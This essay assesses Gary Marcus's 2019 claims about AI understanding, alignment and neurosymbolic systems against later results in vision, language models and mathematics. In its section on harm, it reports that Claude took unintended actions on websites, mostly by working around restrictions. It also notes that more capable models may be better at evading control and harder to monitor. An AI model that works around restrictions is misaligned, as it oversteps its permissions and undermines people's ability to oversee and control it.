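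The first task is to watch a mainstream film the system has never seen, without reading reviews. The system must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise the film without spoilers or made-up details, and answer questions about the characters' motives and how they change. In 2019, Marcus asked only that a system explain why people act as they do. The second task is much the same, but for new novels. The list also includes writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.

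The bet is a poor guide to whether AI understands films, because Brundage could lose it even if a system followed every plot perfectly. Four of the ten tasks are meant to challenge the most proficient humans, and a system that did the other six would still have to do two of those four for him to win.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The judges will apply a more lenient standard, deciding whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has done it. The suggested measure of modest cost is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

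Nobody seems to have run the comprehension challenge as Marcus specified it in 2019, with open-ended questions about a wide range of unfamiliar films and human viewers for comparison, so AI has neither passed nor failed it. This is surprising, because the test wouldn't be very difficult to run. An organiser would need a few dozen new releases, some paid viewers, and graders who don't know which answers came from a machine.

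### A concept of harm

At 1:18:34 Marcus applied the same argument to alignment, which means getting a system to act according to human values. He told Fridman that you can't have alignment with a system that "traffics only in correlations" and doesn't understand concepts like bottles or harm. His example was Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which he gave as "first do no harm". He said a committee might agree on that rule and its exceptions, but somebody would then have to turn "harm" into something a machine can execute. According to Marcus, nobody could do that in Python, a programming language, or in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks.

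On this view, an AI system can't be aligned without a concept of harm. Marcus did not claim that the concept is enough, and it obviously isn't, since a swindler understands harm and causes it anyway.

Models have come a long way towards meeting the condition. When Marcus asked GPT-2 what happens if you drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle, its answer was that you would probably "get sick of it fast". In the 2022 re-test, the later GPT-3's answer was that you would probably die, with a description of the burns. That is an easy case, because the model could have learned the answer from any safety leaflet. The refusals of today's chatbots are stronger evidence. Companies train them to turn down dangerous requests, but users phrase those requests in ways that no engineer listed beforehand. The refusals are far from perfect, but they would hardly work at all if the models couldn't recognise harm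 in new cases.

Developers describe what they want in ordinary language and train the model on examples and feedback, so they don't have to define harm in Python. This avoids the translation problem without really solving it, because nobody can inspect the network and find the definition it has learned.

A model that recognises harm may still not follow instructions. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. A missing concept seems an unlikely explanation for most of these cases, because getting around an obstacle usually takes some understanding of it, though Marcus could argue that the system hadn't really understood the restriction. His necessary condition still holds, but his advice that the first thing to do is "replace deep learning with deep understanding" is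 harder to defend, because a system that understands more may also be better at evading control.

Marcus now worries that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it. In his September post on Astra, he noted that the model appeared harder to monitor than its predecessors, and said that nobody should want more capable models that are harder to monitor. It also appeared easier to align, and he wasn't sure why.

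Marcus has sided with neither the optimists nor the most alarmed. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) rejected OpenAI chief Sam Altman's case for trusting the company and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's assurance that everything will be fine. He was equally dismissive of Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Marcus wants AI to be regulated. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies cannot be left to police themselves. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that, a week later, Marcus warned that AI will cause deaths and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. His position has hardly changed since 2019, when he told Fridman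 that software engineers and the owners of huge technology companies shouldn't be the only ones writing the rules.

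## Built-in structure and hybrid systems

Marcus proposed addressing these failures with a hybrid system, in which a neural network would recognise the bottle and rules would infer what it does. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (45:48), he added that the rules would have to handle quantities and probabilities better than those of the 1980s did. In his 2020 paper, Marcus called for an architecture that combines networks with symbols, a large store of knowledge, ways of reasoning over it, and cognitive models. He wrote that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

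Small systems of this kind already existed. Jiayuan Mao of MIT used a neural network to pick out the objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while Mao's hybrid needed a tenth as many and still reached 92% with a hundredth as many. Once the network has located two objects, the program compares their positions in the same way whatever they are, so the system doesn't have to be trained on every pair. But coloured balls and cubes are an easy case, because a programmer can list the possible kinds of question in advance.

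### Convolution and the vision transformer

Marcus's model case of innate structure was convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears (33:22). In a convolutional layer, the output at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where x is the image and the sum runs over a small window of offsets a and b. Because the weights w don't depend on i or j, a 3 × 3 window needs only nine of them. Connecting every pixel of a 224 × 224 image to every unit in a layer of the same size, with a separate weight for each connection, would take about 2.5 billion.

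Marcus wanted more built-in structure of this kind. He also guessed that children are born with notions of space, time, places, causation and other agents, as well as a kind of mental algebra (1:00:17), but he didn't insist that AI should start with the same things.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced Google's vision transformer, which has less built-in structure than a convolutional network. It cuts an image into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. It still has some built-in structure, because it applies the same weights to every patch, but it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but matched or beat them when pretrained on 300 million.

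Many language models that accept images now use a vision transformer to process them. Convolutional networks remain competitive, and a Google DeepMind team reported in 2023 that they performed about as well as vision transformers when given similar amounts of computation. Marcus was right that building in a suitable assumption makes learning more efficient. But the advantage mostly disappeared with enough images, and researchers found it easier to collect images than to find more ideas as good as convolution.

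### Cyc

Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, was the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. Its logicians entered rules such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", from which a program could infer that seeing your child would make you smile. At 49:47 Marcus said that the project had stuck too closely to logic and represented too little about probabilities. If each of these two rules holds 90% of the time and the exceptions are independent, both hold only 81% of the time, and longer chains of rules are less reliable still.

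Marcus thought people had wrongly treated the failure of Cyc, a single project conceived 30 years earlier, as the failure of a whole approach. Many researchers had also dismissed deep learning in 2010, before faster chips and larger data sets made it work. The comparison is fair, but it only shows that Cyc's approach might still succeed. Cyc has since grown to more than 25 million axioms without a comparable breakthrough, while language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text.

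Marcus himself described a difficulty at 46:40 that partly explains this. People paid to write down facts about bottles leave out the obvious ones, though they would recognise them as true if they saw them. Ordinary text helps because a writer who never states that bottles hold liquid will still have a character fill one. Companies also pay people to rate chatbots' answers, and recognising a good answer is much easier for the raters than writing down everything they know.

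In 2023 Marcus and Lenat reported an attempt to use GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's formal language. The output looked right at first, but one of its statements meant that the date was touching a blue object. GPT-3 was already an old model by then, so the result is only weak evidence of what a current model could do for Cyc.

### The bitter lesson

At 52:53 Fridman raised the best-known argument against building in knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin because computation keeps getting cheaper. He also wrote that researchers should not build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. His list is nearly the reverse of Marcus's, and it includes symmetries,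 one of which is the assumption behind convolution.

Marcus answered with a question, "The most effective at what?" He agreed with Sutton about classifying images and sounds and about some reinforcement learning. But he said that building a better ladder doesn't mean you can build a ladder to the moon, and that there was "no actual progress" on language understanding and common sense. In his 2020 paper, he argued that Sutton's examples came from closed problems such as games and speech recognition, while everyday reasoning can involve anything.

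That answer has held up poorly. GPT-3 had the same basic design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, and a later version with some further training succeeded on more than half of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Marcus now says he was criticizing scaling as people defined it in 2022, which meant using more data and computation in the first stage of training. Later progress did also come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer, but these general methods also use more computation, so they fit Sutton's argument at least as well as Marcus's.

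In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself criticized LLMs for imitating what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs. He shares some of Marcus's doubts but wants the opposite remedy. According to Scientific American, he thinks adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake".

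*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses hand-built structure and no neural network. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. AlexNot uses an evolutionary method and built-in pattern detectors to search for a short program that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task.

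GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. This isn't strictly comparable with AlexNot's score, which comes from tasks that anyone can study in advance, whereas ARC Prize normally verifies commercial models on tasks it keeps private. A frontier model also costs far more to run. These differences don't come close to explaining Astra's lead of more than 80 points, since the public tasks should have made the test easier for AlexNot.

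AlexNot did better when Case and Danger combined it with the best neural entry from the previous year's contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Claude helped them write the code.

### AlphaGo and the relabelling forecast

Marcus's example for his forecast that researchers would relabel hybrids as deep learning was AlphaGo (1:13:11). Its classical part, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible moves and repeatedly decides which branch to explore next. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of

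Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has found so far beyond that move, P is the probability a neural network assigns to the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves at that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and 60 tries scores about 0.57. Another with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and only 10 tries scores about 0.72, so the search tries the second move next, although its Q is slightly lower. Neural networks supply P and much of the information behind Q, while ordinary code stores the tree and applies the rules of Go. Marcus noted that deep learning alone plays worse.

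In *The Third AI Summer* (2022), the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids into six types by how their parts fit together. Three arrangements cover most of the systems in this dispute.

| System | Arrangement | What the symbolic part does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A program calls a network | Keeps the tree of moves and applies the rules |
| AlphaProof, DeepMind's 2024 theorem prover | A program calls a network | Searches for a proof and checks the steps |
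| LLM that writes and runs code | A network calls a program | Executes the code |
| Coding agent | Both | An outer program calls the LLM again and again, and the LLM calls compilers, tests and search tools |
| Logic tensor network | Symbols inside the network | Gives statements truth values between 0 and 1 that guide the learning |

The variables that Yang and colleagues found inside Llama don't fit neatly into this scheme, because nobody built them in. Kautz's loosest type also includes any network that takes in and puts out symbols, so even GPT-2 was neurosymbolic by that definition. Because the term is so broad, what each part of a system contributes matters more than whether the system counts as a hybrid.

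Marcus was right that researchers would build hybrid systems. Companies tend to call the whole system "a model", but they have been open about the symbolic parts. DeepMind put "tree search" in the title of its 2016 paper on AlphaGo, and OpenAI released a tool called Code Interpreter.

### The claim of vindication

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that the industry had come round to his view without admitting it. His examples were OpenAI's o3, which could write and run Python programs, and xAI's Grok 4, which did much better on a hard exam when it had tools. In May 2026 he extended the argument to harnesses, the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. Marcus (2026) called the trend "absolute vindication" of what he had been saying for 30 years.

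The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates his case well. A player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. To move n rings, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1, or 255 moves for eight rings. If a model writing out those moves gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole list will be correct only about 8% of the time, whereas a program of a few lines works for any number of rings.

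Marcus's essay describes how Apple researchers found that language models failed at eight rings when they weren't allowed to use code, and how another group got much better results by allowing it. This supports his long-standing claim that exact rules are best left to symbolic machinery. The Grok 4 result is weaker evidence because Grok 4 could search the internet as well as run Python, and looking up an answer has little to do with operations over variables.

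Critics replied that Marcus had lowered his standard without saying so. In a Hacker News discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that the essay "looks like a surrender to me". Another defended him, noting that leading researchers had dismissed the need for symbols altogether. That defence is fair in Hinton's case. In 2018 he compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and he credited recent progress to data and not to "people putting programs inside".

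But a network that uses Python differs from the design Marcus described to Fridman. In one example from his essay, o3 wrote a program to draw 60 pieces of fruit in six rows of ten. Python calculated each piece's position but contributed no knowledge about fruit. The network interpreted the request, chose the layout and wrote the code. In Marcus's proposal, the network would recognise the bottle and the symbolic part would reason about it. In o3, the network also does most of the reasoning, and it learned in training how and when to use the tool.

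Marcus partly concedes this. He doubts that a "bolt-on" interpreter is enough for artificial general intelligence, and suspects that keeping an LLM at the core may be a mistake. He also wrote that coding agents inevitably fail on complex tasks that require reasoning. That claim was too strong, since by late 2026 agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

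### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics ought to be the best field for Marcus's approach, because it already has an exact symbolic language. It also has proof checkers, and Lean is the main one used in recent AI results. A mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). If a model writes 2mn instead, testing the case where m and n are both 2 won't reveal the mistake, because both expressions equal 8. The proof checker Lean rejects the step because it has to hold for every m and n. Lean doesn't have to come up with the proof, and someone still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended.

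How much credit the symbolic part deserves depends on when Lean is used. If Lean only checks a finished proof, the network found the proof without it. During a search, Lean can reject a bad step before the network builds on it. In training, it can check millions of attempts without a person grading them, and the network learns from the ones that pass.

AlphaProof used Lean in both training and search. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof and DeepMind's geometry system together scored 28 points out of 42. People had first translated the problems into formal language. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, published that month, Marcus (2024) presented these systems as a sign of what would come after chatbots.

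A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with systems that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's model had no tools. The Olympiad's problems were new, which avoided a concern that Davis and Marcus (2025) had raised three months earlier in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, that models might have seen benchmark problems in training. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* plays down the achievement because the five problems the systems solved required nothing that earlier models hadn't shown, and neither system solved the hard sixth one. That's a reasonable objection to claims about creativity, but the language models still beat the previous year's hybrid without using a proof checker.

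The 2026 results are far more important mathematically, but it's harder to tell what produced them. On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of new results from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 papers. The next day, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the procedure, the training or the failure rate. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He concluded that the work might be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. His complaint was fair, because without those details nobody can say how much of the method would carry over to other fields.

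On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean by the next day. OpenAI gave the dates in its post "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. The order of events suggests that the model found the argument first and Lean then confirmed it. Lean could still have graded the model's practice proofs during training, in which case the symbolic system helped even if it took no part in the final search.

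A month later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its library, mathlib, verified it.

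Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave two reasons not to overinterpret it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof also relied heavily on Lean and on mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over many years.

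Mathlib is probably the best evidence for Marcus's view that learning should be combined with symbols. It is a huge store of knowledge that people wrote down in a formal language, much as Lenat wanted to do with common sense. It works because "prime number" has an exact definition and no exceptions, unlike a common-sense claim such as "people love their children". That difference may explain why the same approach has been so hard to apply to everyday objects such as bottles and wallets.

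Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. The comparison fits Lean and mathlib better than Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude for programming, writing and much else. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the proof's methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Marcus agrees that testing is what matters, but thinks strict verification is hard to achieve outside mathematics. Software is in between, because a computer can run thousands of tests on a program in minutes, but passing them all doesn't prove that the program does what its users need.
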